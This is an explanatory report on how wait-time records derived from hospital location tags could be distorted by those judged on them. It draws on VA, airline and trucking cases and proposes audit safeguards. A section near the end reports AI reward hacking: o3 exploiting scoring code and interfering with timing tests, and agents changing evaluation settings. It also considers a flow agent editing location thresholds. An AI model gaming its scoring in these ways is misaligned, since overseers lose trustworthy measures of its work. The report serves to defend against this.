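Complaints of this kind correct errors that inconvenience someone. A departure time recorded five minutes too early causes no trouble on the ward, even if it brings the visit under a time limit. People in a hospital also have different interests. The porter wants to know whether the bed is clean, while the executive who championed the purchase may have to defend it to the board. If the hospital's own flow team operates the agent, the customer that is supposed to insist on accurate figures is also being judged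 by them.

The last argument is that a second set of tags, sensors and software would be expensive, and the two systems would disagree. TeleTracking argues that coordination fails when each department has different information about how many patients are in each place. This is surely right for staff trying to find a bed, who would have to phone the ward if two screens showed different beds as free.

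Judging the agent is a different task, which a hospital might do a few times a year, and disagreement between sources helps with it. If the tag data show a patient leaving at 12:00 and a porter's log shows her leaving at 13:30, an investigator knows which visit to examine. The hospital can give staff a single live view and check a sample of visits against another source, which would cost far less than fitting every room with a second sensor.

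## Do recorded times shift when the party being measured controls the record?

There seems to be no documented case of a hospital or vendor tuning its location rules to improve a figure. That is weak evidence that it never happens, because published studies rarely examine the rules. For example, *Characterization of emergency department abandonment using a real-time location system*, an American study of walkouts, used tag reads to learn about patients, not to check the location system's settings.

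A rule change would also be harder to spot than falsely typed times. Staff who alter individual entries have most reason to change those just over a limit, so an analyst can see too many visits recorded at 3 hours 59 minutes and too few at 4 hours 1 minute. If an administrator instead changes the rule to take five minutes off every departure time, no new cluster forms just under the limit, and the record looks as it would if patients had left five minutes sooner.

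The closest evidence comes from other records controlled by the party being measured. Most of it concerns edited entries, but one case involved a setting.

### A default date in Omaha

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for military veterans. If a VA hospital can't see a patient within a set time, which is 28 days for most specialist care, it must offer the option of an outside provider. Each referral includes the earliest date that the referring clinician considers appropriate for the appointment. If that date is more than 28 days away, the wait can't qualify the patient for outside care.

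In March 2024, managers at the VA hospital in Omaha, Nebraska, had the clinically indicated date field filled in automatically with a date 29 days ahead. The VA Office of Inspector General's *A Prohibited Default in the Clinically Indicated Date Field* (2025) reports that the default lasted 36 days. Clinicians could change the date, but the hospital had not trained them to do so. In that period, 8,517 referrals for 6,029 veterans had a date exactly 29 days ahead. Clinicians may have chosen some of those dates themselves, and a hospital analyst told the inspectors that these were difficult to separate from the defaults.

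The managers made the change because they believed clinicians were asking for appointments sooner than patients needed them, which sent patients elsewhere when the VA had room. They may have been right about some patients, but the default applied whatever the patient's condition, and it moved dates in the direction that kept patients in-house. The hospital spent about $259 million on outside care that year. Before the change, other VA officials warned the director and the chief of staff that policy did not allow a default.

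This case resembles the worry about location rules because a few managers changed one setting, they could defend the change, and the data didn't show which dates the change had produced. But the setting affected patients' eligibility, not a performance score, and no sensors were involved.

Two people exposed the change by complaining to a hotline. The order to make it was recorded only in emails. The inspectors also found a sharp rise in referrals dated beyond the limit, which is easy to see when a default gives thousands of entries the same value. A higher dwell threshold would shift different patients' times by different amounts, so the times would not cluster at one value.

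### Typed dates in Phoenix

Ten years earlier, a much larger VA scandal began in Phoenix, Arizona. In its interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), the VA Office of Inspector General recalculated how long a sample of 226 new patients had waited for their first primary care appointments.

| | Official data | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
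| Waited more than 14 days | 43% | About 84% |

The inspectors believed most of the missing time fell between a patient's request and the day somebody created the appointment, because the official clock started only then. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official list, so their clocks had not started. The 115 days overstate how long some patients went without any care, since at least a quarter of the 226 had been treated elsewhere in the Phoenix system, for example in the emergency room.

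For existing patients, the wait was counted from the date the patient wanted to be seen. The VA Office of Inspector General's final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), describes how schedulers entered a different date. They would find a free appointment, ask whether it suited the patient, leave the program, and then enter the appointment date as the one the patient had wanted, so the recorded wait was zero days. Of 40 primary care schedulers and supervisors, 30 said they had based the desired date on availability. In the official data, 66% of existing patients' primary care appointments had a wait of zero.

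Eleven staff also said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days or been told to. Seven of them described booking the same appointment again with a later desired date, which overwrote the old one. The hospital's director had received a pay rise and an $8,495 award after claiming large improvements in access, but the VA later withdrew both. By August 2014 the inspectors had opened investigations at 93 sites and reported that manipulation of waiting times was prevalent across the VA's health system.

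The Phoenix case is strong evidence that recorded waits can differ greatly from real ones when the people who keep the record are judged by it. It is weaker evidence about location rules, because dozens of staff were changing or withholding individual entries. Tags would not have helped, since most of these patients were waiting at home.

One of the Phoenix practices has a parallel in a hospital with tags. Twenty-eight staff said they had printed or received patients' details on paper instead of booking an appointment or adding the patient to the official list, and some kept the printouts in their desks for weeks. If an emergency department starts its clock when a nurse links a wristband to a patient, a shortage of nurses at the door would also leave part of the wait unrecorded, even if the sensors worked perfectly from then on.

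### Departures just before the four-hour limit

When hospitals have a time limit for emergency visits, many departures are recorded just before it. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* credits Locker and Mason, who studied emergency departments in England, with identifying this spike. Staff may cause it by hurrying to finish with patients who are nearly out of time, moving patients to a ward where their time no longer counts toward the limit, or entering a departure time that is too early.

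Some of the English speed-up was probably real. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) compared recorded lengths of stay with an estimate of what they would have been without the four-hour target. It concluded that the target shortened waits by 19 minutes for affected patients and reduced mortality by 14%. Falsifying departure times would not reduce deaths, so if the mortality estimate is right, the target must have changed care as well as records.

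Gruber and colleagues also found that the target led doctors to admit more patients to hospital. Admission stops the clock, so part of the spike may be patients who moved to a ward when they could have gone home a little later. Their recorded departure times would be accurate and would match the tag data, but because of the time limit, "left within four hours" would include more people who were still in hospital.

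*New Zealand's emergency department target* reports that many commentators credit England's target with large improvements, because waits in Scotland and Wales, which had no such target, did not improve in the same way. But English hospitals faced sanctions for poor results. If the comparison relies on times that those hospitals recorded themselves, it can't distinguish faster care from more favourable recording.

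*Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* reports that critics have accused English hospitals of "gaming" and "cheating", but accusations don't show how many recorded times were false. The New Zealand study of gaming used a test that can give a rough estimate. The limit there was six hours, or 360 minutes. The researchers took all visits recorded as lasting 360 to 369 minutes at four hospitals and counted how many were recorded as exactly 360. With honest recording, about 10% should be. If a hospital had 200 such visits and 60 were recorded as exactly 360 minutes, instead of the expected 20, about 40 patients had probably stayed longer than recorded.

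This test works because people round numbers. Location software doesn't, so a hospital with automatic times would pass even if somebody had moved its exit times by five minutes. A spike in exits just before the limit would also be harder to interpret, because a flow agent might be giving priority to patients who could still leave in time.

### Airlines that typed their arrivals and airlines that didn't

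The best evidence on automatic recording comes from American airlines. The US Department of Transportation counts a flight as on time if it reaches the gate less than 15 minutes late, and ranks airlines by their share of on-time flights. In the 1990s, some aircraft reported their arrival through an onboard computer, while pilots or ground staff recorded the time by hand for others. The two methods can therefore be compared under the same 15-minute limit.

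The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Air Carrier Arrival Data* (1998) followed a complaint that two airlines were falsifying arrival data. Among eight airlines, about 2.2% of manually recorded flights were recorded as exactly 14 minutes late, compared with 1.2% of automatically recorded flights. At one of the accused airlines, the share of manually recorded flights was over 5.2%.

Auditors then went to eight airports unannounced and timed arrivals themselves. They agreed with the airlines about whether a flight was on time in 367 of 372 cases, and found no significant evidence of falsification. But the sample was too small to settle the matter, because it included only 160 manually recorded arrivals. At the average rate, only three or four of those would have been exactly 14 minutes late, whether or not anyone was cheating.

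Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2011), in *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*, analyzed about three million flights. They predicted each flight's delay at the moment it landed by adding its usual taxi time. For example, a plane that landed nine minutes late and normally took six minutes to reach the gate was predicted to be 15 minutes late. They then checked whether flights close to the limit beat their predictions more often than other flights did.

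Recorded times did shift at Continental, which from 1995 paid each full-time employee $65 in any month when the airline ranked in the top five. Flights with a predicted delay of 15 to 16 minutes had taxi times about 13%, or 47 seconds, shorter than flights with predicted delays under ten minutes. TWA showed a similar pattern after it introduced a bonus in 1996, but not before. In the researchers' simulations, this was enough to raise an airline's ranking by at least one place.

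The table uses later results from Forbes, Lederman and Tombe's *Online Appendix to "Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices"*. It compares flights from 1995 to 2000 that had a predicted delay of 16 to 17 minutes with flights that had a predicted delay of under ten minutes. It shows how much more likely the first group was to arrive exactly two minutes earlier than predicted, and so count as on time. At most airlines, about 10% of all flights arrived exactly two minutes earlier than predicted.

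| Airline | Manual recording | Automatic recording |
|---|---|---|
| American, Northwest, United, US Airways | – | 1.2 to 2.4 points |
| Alaska, America West, Southwest | 4.9 to 13.7 points | – |
| Delta | 4.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Continental, with bonus | 15.6 points | 10.4 points |
| TWA, with bonus | 22.9 points | 11.9 points |

At every airline that used both methods, the effect was larger on planes with manual recording. With automatic recording, it was a third smaller at Continental and about half as large at TWA. These comparisons are approximate because the researchers had to infer which planes used manual recording from how often their delays were exactly zero.

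Southwest provides a cleaner test because it switched from manual to automatic recording. Before the switch, staff rounded many delays to a multiple of five, but near the limit the recorded times bunched at 14 minutes instead of 15. Afterward, the extra chance of arriving exactly two minutes ahead fell from 7.4 percentage points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Much of the suspicious bunching disappeared when a machine recorded the time, which supports the vendors' case for tags. A hospital that replaces typed milestone times with tag-detected ones should expect less manipulation of individual times.

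The remaining effect at Continental and TWA is harder to interpret. Forbes and colleagues conclude that some of it was a real reduction in taxi times. *How do firms respond to quality disclosure requirements?* (American Economic Association, 2015) suggests that the airlines could have achieved this by giving gates and ground crews to flights near the limit. That would get some passengers off sooner but might delay others. The researchers looked for delays to other flights and found none, but could not rule them out.

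The definition of "arrival" may also have contributed. The ten airlines in the DOT audit used five definitions, from setting the parking brake to opening the passenger door. Continental counted a flight as arrived when either the passenger door or the cargo door opened. The cargo door opened first on three-quarters of the flights where auditors could see both. A ground crew could therefore make the automatically recorded arrival time earlier by hurrying to open the cargo door, without letting anyone off the plane sooner. There is no evidence that Continental chose the definition for this reason, or that its crews took advantage of it. But an onboard computer could not have prevented crews from doing so, just as a hospital's sensors cannot distinguish a consultation from a doctor's brief stop at the bedside.

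The regulator now specifies which event sets the recorded time. Under the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number 40* (2025), a flight normally counts as arrived when the pilot sets the parking brake. Airlines may instead use a docking system that detects the plane's position. In one such system, a plane counts as departed when it moves more than a metre from its mark within 15 seconds, and the software subtracts 15 seconds from the recorded time. This rule works much like a dwell threshold with a stamping policy, except that it is public.

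Even when arrivals are recorded automatically, airlines can change reported delays by changing the schedule. As Forbes, Lederman and Wither (2019) point out in *Quality disclosure when firms set their own quality targets*, a delay is the difference between the actual and scheduled arrival times, and the airline sets the schedule. Adding ten minutes to a flight's scheduled time can make it count as on time without the plane flying any faster. This is closer to editing a hospital's location rules than a gate agent's manual entry would be.

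Control of a record doesn't always lead to distortion, however. American, United and US Airways introduced bonuses after 2002, but American and United paid them only for first or second place, and US Airways only for first. In the first year of each scheme, United's employees earned a bonus in one month, and employees at the other two airlines never earned one. Forbes and colleagues found no bunching under these schemes and suspect that the targets were too hard to reach. By the same logic, a hospital just short of its target has more reason to adjust a rule than one far behind.

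### AI systems that change their own scores

All these cases involve people, who mostly altered entries or worked around a rule. Research on AI agents gives more direct evidence about changes to the scoring itself.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in less than 1% at a larger set, mostly of software tasks. METR thought this was probably because the model could see the scoring code in the first set. In some attempts to make a program run faster, o3 interfered with how the test measured time. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), some of the company's agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026.

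These agents could run commands on the computers they were using, and o3 received a score for each task. A flow agent that can only suggest which patient should have the next bed has far fewer ways to affect its results, and a hospital might score it only once a month. A flow agent with an administrator's login to the location software would be more like the tested agents, because it could read and change the dwell threshold. METR's results suggest that seeing how a score is calculated can make a model much more likely to exploit it.

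## What would make the derived record independent?

A hospital needs several safeguards because each one blocks a different way of changing a milestone. For example, denying a flow agent a login to the location software doesn't stop the agent's operator or vendor from changing the rules.

### Keeping the raw reads out of the operator's hands

Someone outside the agent's operation, such as a university department or a hospital group's audit office, can hold a copy of the raw reads. The location system has to send this copy before it smooths, merges or drops anything. The outsider also needs the other data the rules use, such as discharge orders, bed assignments and the links between tags and patients. With both, the outsider can recalculate any milestone without asking the vendor.

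American trucking has a similar requirement. An electronic logging device (ELD) connects to a truck's engine and records when the driver is driving, so that inspectors can enforce limits on working hours. The federal rules, published online in eCFR's *Hours of Service of Drivers*, say an ELD must not let anyone alter or erase the original information or the data streams behind it. A driver who corrects an entry must explain why, and the device keeps the original. The device also numbers events in a continuous sequence, so a deleted event should leave a gap.

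If nobody logs in, the ELD still records the driving under an account for an unidentified driver. A hospital should likewise keep reads from tags that are not linked to a patient. In the earlier example of a patient discharged too soon from the lobby, the software unlinked her tag at noon. The tag's reads after noon would be the evidence that she went back to her room.

Marini's 35 million rows, a month of data from one operating ward, would take up less than two gigabytes at 50 bytes a row. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, because the reads show where each nurse went on every shift, including during breaks. The hospital can replace names with codes, hold the key to those codes itself, and set a date for deleting the data.

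A hospital that doesn't want to hand over the reads can instead send the outsider a hash of the file every night. A hash is a short string calculated from the file's contents. If anyone later changes even one read, the file will almost certainly no longer match the hash the outsider holds. But the outsider can't recover a deleted file from its hash. Neither method helps with data that were wrong from the start, for instance because a nurse was carrying the patient's wristband or a technician had turned down a sensor.

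### Storing the rule version with every milestone

The record could include a rules version, so that "in room, 10:52" would become "in room, 10:52, rules version 14". The version would cover the software, zone map, time thresholds, business rules and order of the steps. An auditor could then see at once whether a yearly average mixed milestones from two sets of rules.

Taximeters already work roughly like this. A fare depends on distance, time and a tariff, much as a recorded wait depends on tag reads and rules. WELMEC's *Software Guide* (2026), advice from a group of European measurement authorities, explains that a taximeter must be able to output the identity of its tariff as well as the fare. The guide identifies the tariff by a checksum, a short code calculated from the tariff itself. This is safer than a version number typed by hand, because someone could edit a rule without changing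 the number.

The version also has to point to a log of what changed. OIML's *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023) is guidance from the International Organisation of Legal Metrology, which works to harmonise national rules for scales, meters and similar instruments. It calls for a log with the time of each change, the setting, and its old and new values. WELMEC's minimum is only the time and the setting. With that minimum, a hospital could see that somebody had changed the dwell threshold for room 12, but not whether it had gone from 120 seconds to 30 or from 30 to 120.

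OIML also describes a counter that goes up by one whenever someone changes a protected setting and that nobody can reset. An inspector notes the number and checks it at the next visit. If an administrator lowers a threshold for a month and then restores it, the counter will have gone up by two even though the settings look unchanged.

Location software that uses machine learning is harder to identify exactly, because its behaviour depends on numerical weights that may change as it learns. One of OIML's example solutions is to hash the weights each time they change, log the hash and keep the matching file.

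A version number identifies the rules that produced a milestone but doesn't show whether those rules were good. Recording it also requires the vendor's cooperation, because HL7's draft location message has no common field for it. If the vendor refuses, the hospital could export its settings every day and match milestones to them by date, but the export would omit any parameters the hospital can't see. OIML's guidance rules out hidden or undocumented parameters.

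### Separating editing from being judged

Nobody whose results depend on the record should be able to change its rules. A flow agent should therefore have no access to the settings page and should not be able to edit anything that switches a rule on or off, such as a patient's category. The flow team can report errors and propose changes. Someone whose results don't depend on the record then approves or rejects each proposal, and an IT administrator enters the approved changes.

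Under the trucking rules, too, software may suggest a change to a driver's recorded status, but the driver must confirm or reject it. However, the driver works for the company that may benefit from the change. A hospital approver who reports to the executive who bought the agent has much the same conflict of interest.

Even when corrections need approval, the flow team could still choose to propose only those that shorten recorded waits. Checking a random sample of visits for errors, including visits recorded as on time, would remedy this. The log should also name whoever proposed each change, especially if it was the agent.

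This takes time, and a small hospital may have only one person who understands the software. Some fixes can't wait for approval, such as correcting a zone label that sends porters to the wrong ward. The hospital can correct the live screen immediately and leave the rules used to judge the agent unchanged.

### Freezing the rules during an evaluation

The hospital can write down the rules for judging the agent before the agent starts work and leave them unchanged until the evaluation ends. This stops a team from keeping only the revisions that lower the figure.

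The trucking rules go further by writing some thresholds into the regulation. A truck counts as moving once its speed passes a threshold that can be set no higher than 5 mph. It counts as stopped after three consecutive seconds at zero. If a driver's status is "driving" and the truck hasn't moved for five minutes, the ELD prompts the driver to confirm that status. If the driver doesn't respond within a minute, the ELD changes the status to "on duty, not driving". The five-minute and one-minute limits "must not be configurable". If a company could cut the five minutes to 30 seconds, it might be able to exclude long red lights from its drivers' recorded driving hours.

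Even these rules leave some labeling to the company and its drivers. A trucking company decides which of its drivers may mark a trip as personal use or as a move within a yard, and such trips don't count as driving time. The ELD must record any change to this permission and show the change to the driver at login. A hospital could likewise record changes to its zone labels and notify the ward whenever someone relabels a hallway as a treatment area.

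Freezing the rules has drawbacks. A mistake discovered in the second month stays in the official result until the end, so the hospital should publish a corrected figure beside the frozen one. An agent can also learn to satisfy a fixed rule. A software update during the evaluation, such as a security fix, could still change the output.

### Replaying the old rules on the new data

If the rules do change, a hospital with the raw reads can work out how much of an improvement came from the change. It does this by running the reads from one period through the rules from another. Let M(data, rules) be the figure, such as a median wait, that a set of data gives under a set of rules. The reported change then splits into two parts:

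```
M(new data, new rules) − M(old data, old rules)

  =  M(new data, old rules) − M(old data, old rules)    operational
  +  M(new data, new rules) − M(new data, old rules)    from the rules
```

Suppose a department's median wait for a room was 64 minutes in the year before it installed a flow agent and 52 minutes in the year after. The hospital also lowered its dwell threshold between the two years. An auditor runs the second year's reads through the first year's rules and gets 61 minutes. Of the 12-minute reduction the hospital reported, 3 minutes (64 − 61) came from operational changes and 9 minutes (61 − 52) came from the change in rules.

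The work has four steps:

1. Run the old rules on the old data. The result should be 64, the published figure. If it is 66, something is missing, perhaps the order in which the software merged and dropped events, and the auditor has to find it before going on.
2. Run the new rules on the new data, which should give 52.
3. Run the old rules on the new data, which gives 61.
4. Run the new rules on the old data.

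The formula doesn't use the fourth result, but it is a useful check. Suppose it is 54 minutes.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 64 | 54 |
| New data | 61 | 52 |

Under the new rules, the operational improvement is two minutes (54 to 52) instead of three, and the rule change accounts for ten. The two splits differ because a lower dwell threshold shortens the recorded wait only for patients who step briefly into a room, and the two years had different patients. The gap is small here, but if the splits gave operational improvements of eight minutes and one minute, the hospital couldn't say how much waits had improved without specifying the rules, so an auditor should publish all four numbers.

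Replay doesn't show which rules are better. If the old threshold missed real treatment, the new rules may be the right ones, and the fair comparison is 54 with 52. An operational improvement also might not be the agent's work, since the hospital may have hired more nurses or had a milder flu season. Some of the three minutes could also come from patients whom the agent moved early just to satisfy the rule.

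### When replay fails

Moving the sensors can make a replay misleading. If the hospital moves room 12's sensor from the far wall to the doorway and it detects patients a minute earlier, the new data will show shorter waits even under the old rules. The replay will then count that minute as an operational improvement. New tags, or a change in how often the old ones transmit, can have the same effect. The hospital can measure the difference by running both setups side by side for a couple of weeks, but that means paying for two sets of equipment.

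Replay is also impossible if the system never stored the events that a rule needs. If an update to Stanford's system raised the minimum duration of a logged event from five seconds to 30, nobody could apply an old ten-second threshold to the new data. The vendor of a cloud system may also have stopped running the old version of its location engine. A contract can require the vendor to keep a working copy, or the outsider can write a simpler program that derives milestones directly from the reads.

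A subtler problem is that staff and the agent act on the milestones. If the new rules mark beds as ready sooner, porters will bring patients sooner, and the new reads will record those earlier arrivals. Running the old rules on those reads therefore doesn't show what would have happened that year if the old rules had stayed live. To separate the two effects, the hospital would have to run a trial, for example by alternating the live rules from week to week.

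### Reporting the result under several settings

When more than one setting is reasonable, the hospital can publish the result for each. Chen and colleagues did this in their Taiwanese study of falls. They measured the share of the unit's floor that had stayed more than two metres from every mobile workstation for an hour, and checked whether that share was higher before a fall. They repeated the comparison for every combination of four distances and six lengths of time.

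The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 24 combinations. It was significant at every distance when the time limit was 45 minutes or less, and at none when it was 90. At the main setting of two metres and 60 minutes, it was only just significant, and it would not have been at three metres or 75 minutes. The study covered only eight falls, so any result was likely to be fragile, but a reader who saw only the main setting would not have known how close this one was to losing significance.

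A hospital judging an agent could calculate the change in waits using dwell thresholds of 30, 60 and 120 seconds, recording either the time of the first read or the time the threshold was met, and counting hallway chairs as either treatment spaces or waiting areas. These settings give 12 combinations. If waits fell by two to four minutes in all of them, the choice of settings hardly matters. If the results range from five minutes shorter to three minutes longer, the hospital hasn't shown an improvement. It should choose the combinations, and the one it will use for its headline result, before anyone sees the results.

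Once the hospital has the raw reads, the extra calculations take little effort. They can't reveal an error that affects every setting equally, such as a wristband on the wrong patient.

### Walk tests and surprise observation

To find out whether the record matches what happened, someone has to observe what happened. Chen and colleagues' accuracy test is a good model for the simplest kind of check. Before the study began, the team marked out a typical route through the unit, fixed four tags to a workstation and pushed it along the route at 0.5 to 1 metre per second. They knew the correct positions in advance, so any disagreement was the system's error. The system produced 419 position estimates, and 80% were within 0.554 metres of the true position.

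The team ran the test only once, with tags on a workstation instead of a wrist, and checked positions rather than milestones. A hospital should avoid these limits. A tester can check milestones by wearing an ordinary wristband linked to a dummy patient record and following a timed script. This script assumes a dwell threshold of 120 seconds and a zone map that treats hallway chairs as a waiting area.

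| What the tester does | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Sits in a hallway chair for ten minutes | Still waiting |
| Steps into room 12 for 40 seconds | Still waiting |
| Lies in room 12 for 20 minutes, with the wristband under a blanket for six | One unbroken stay |
| Walks to the main exit and back without a discharge order | No discharge |
| Leaves through the main exit with a discharge order | Discharge at the time on the tester's watch |

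The hospital should repeat the script after every software update or sensor change, and on a few random days. The tester should take a wristband from the ward's normal supply, so that neither staff nor software can treat it differently.

A scripted walk can't show whether nurses put wristbands on the right patients, or whether an exam had finished when the software recorded it as finished. Checking this requires an unannounced observer with a synchronised clock who records events as they happen. Some visits should fall on crowded evenings, when the data are likely to be worst. The hospital should hand over its milestones before it learns which patients the observer timed.

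The number of observations needed depends on the error. If a rule takes five minutes off every departure, 20 observed departures should make it obvious. Rare errors take more observations to detect. An observer who checks 100 visits and finds no errors can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below about 3%, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 30 visits, the limit is about 10%. Following 100 patients one at a time through four-hour visits would take 400 hours, but an observer at a doorway can time many patients in one shift.

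### What happened when nobody checked the loggers

The trucking rules also show how safeguards fail when nobody tests them. On 12 November 2026, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which enforces them, took 133 ELDs off its list of registered devices, the most it had ever removed at once. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that some providers allegedly let trucking companies phone a support line to erase driving time and invent rest periods while the trucks were on the road. Others allegedly uploaded false logs during roadside inspections, or produced logs showing trucks at 130 mph, which made the driving time look shorter.

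The rules already prohibited erasing the original data, and the fixed thresholds did not protect against a provider that changed the data behind them. Manufacturers certify their own electronic logging devices (ELDs). The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration had tightened its vetting about a year earlier, but a commentator quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, called the agency's involvement "procedural rather than technical". *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the American Trucking Associations, an industry group, now wants independent certification like Canada's.

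A contract clause forbidding the vendor to edit milestones would have the same weakness if only the vendor could tell whether it had complied. Some checks are simple. Anyone who divided distance by time could have caught the truck doing 130 mph, and WELMEC asks for taximeters to check that their distance signals are plausible. A hospital can look for tags that cross the building in two seconds, but this will catch only careless manipulation.

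Independent certification would be harder for a location system than for a scale. An inspector can test a scale with a known weight, but there is no equivalent reference for "exam complete." Someone would first have to define in writing when an exam ends, and observers would have to apply that definition consistently.

### A minimum package and a fuller one

A hospital checking whether its own agent works needs less protection than a government that publishes waiting times or an insurer that pays for shorter ones. The table lists suggested protections for each.

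| | One hospital judging its agent | Public reporting or payment |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reads | A copy that neither the flow team nor the vendor can delete | A copy or nightly hash with a body outside both the hospital and the vendor |
| Rules | Written down before the agent starts, with settings exported daily | Published by the regulator or payer, with a version code on every milestone |
| Editing | No rights for the agent, and approval from outside the flow team | No change without outside approval, plus a counter that nobody can reset |
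| Calculation | An analyst outside the flow team replays the old rules at the end | The outside body calculates the figures itself |
| Settings reported | Three or four combinations | A full set, chosen in advance |
| Field checks | Walk tests before and after, and about 50 observed visits | Unannounced visits throughout the year |
| Unapproved change | Disclosed beside the result | The result for that period doesn't count |

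The minimum package is mostly staff time and export features that the hospital should ask for before signing a contract. It depends on the hospital wanting an honest answer, and it fails if the analyst and the flow team both report to an executive who needs the agent to succeed.

Once the figures are public or affect payment, the hospital is also being judged, so its own audit office is no longer independent. The penalty in the last row comes from WELMEC's guidance, which requires an instrument to mark its results as invalid, or keep evidence that they are invalid, after a change the rules don't permit. Without such a penalty, a hospital that altered its rules would risk only having to change them back.

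The money at stake can justify the extra cost of observation. Suppose a contract pays the agent's vendor $10,000 for every minute the agent takes off the median wait. In the replay example, the reported improvement of 12 minutes would earn the vendor $120,000, which is $90,000 more than it would earn for the operational improvement of three minutes.

A hospital that can adopt only one safeguard should save the raw reads, because it can replay them or try other settings years later.
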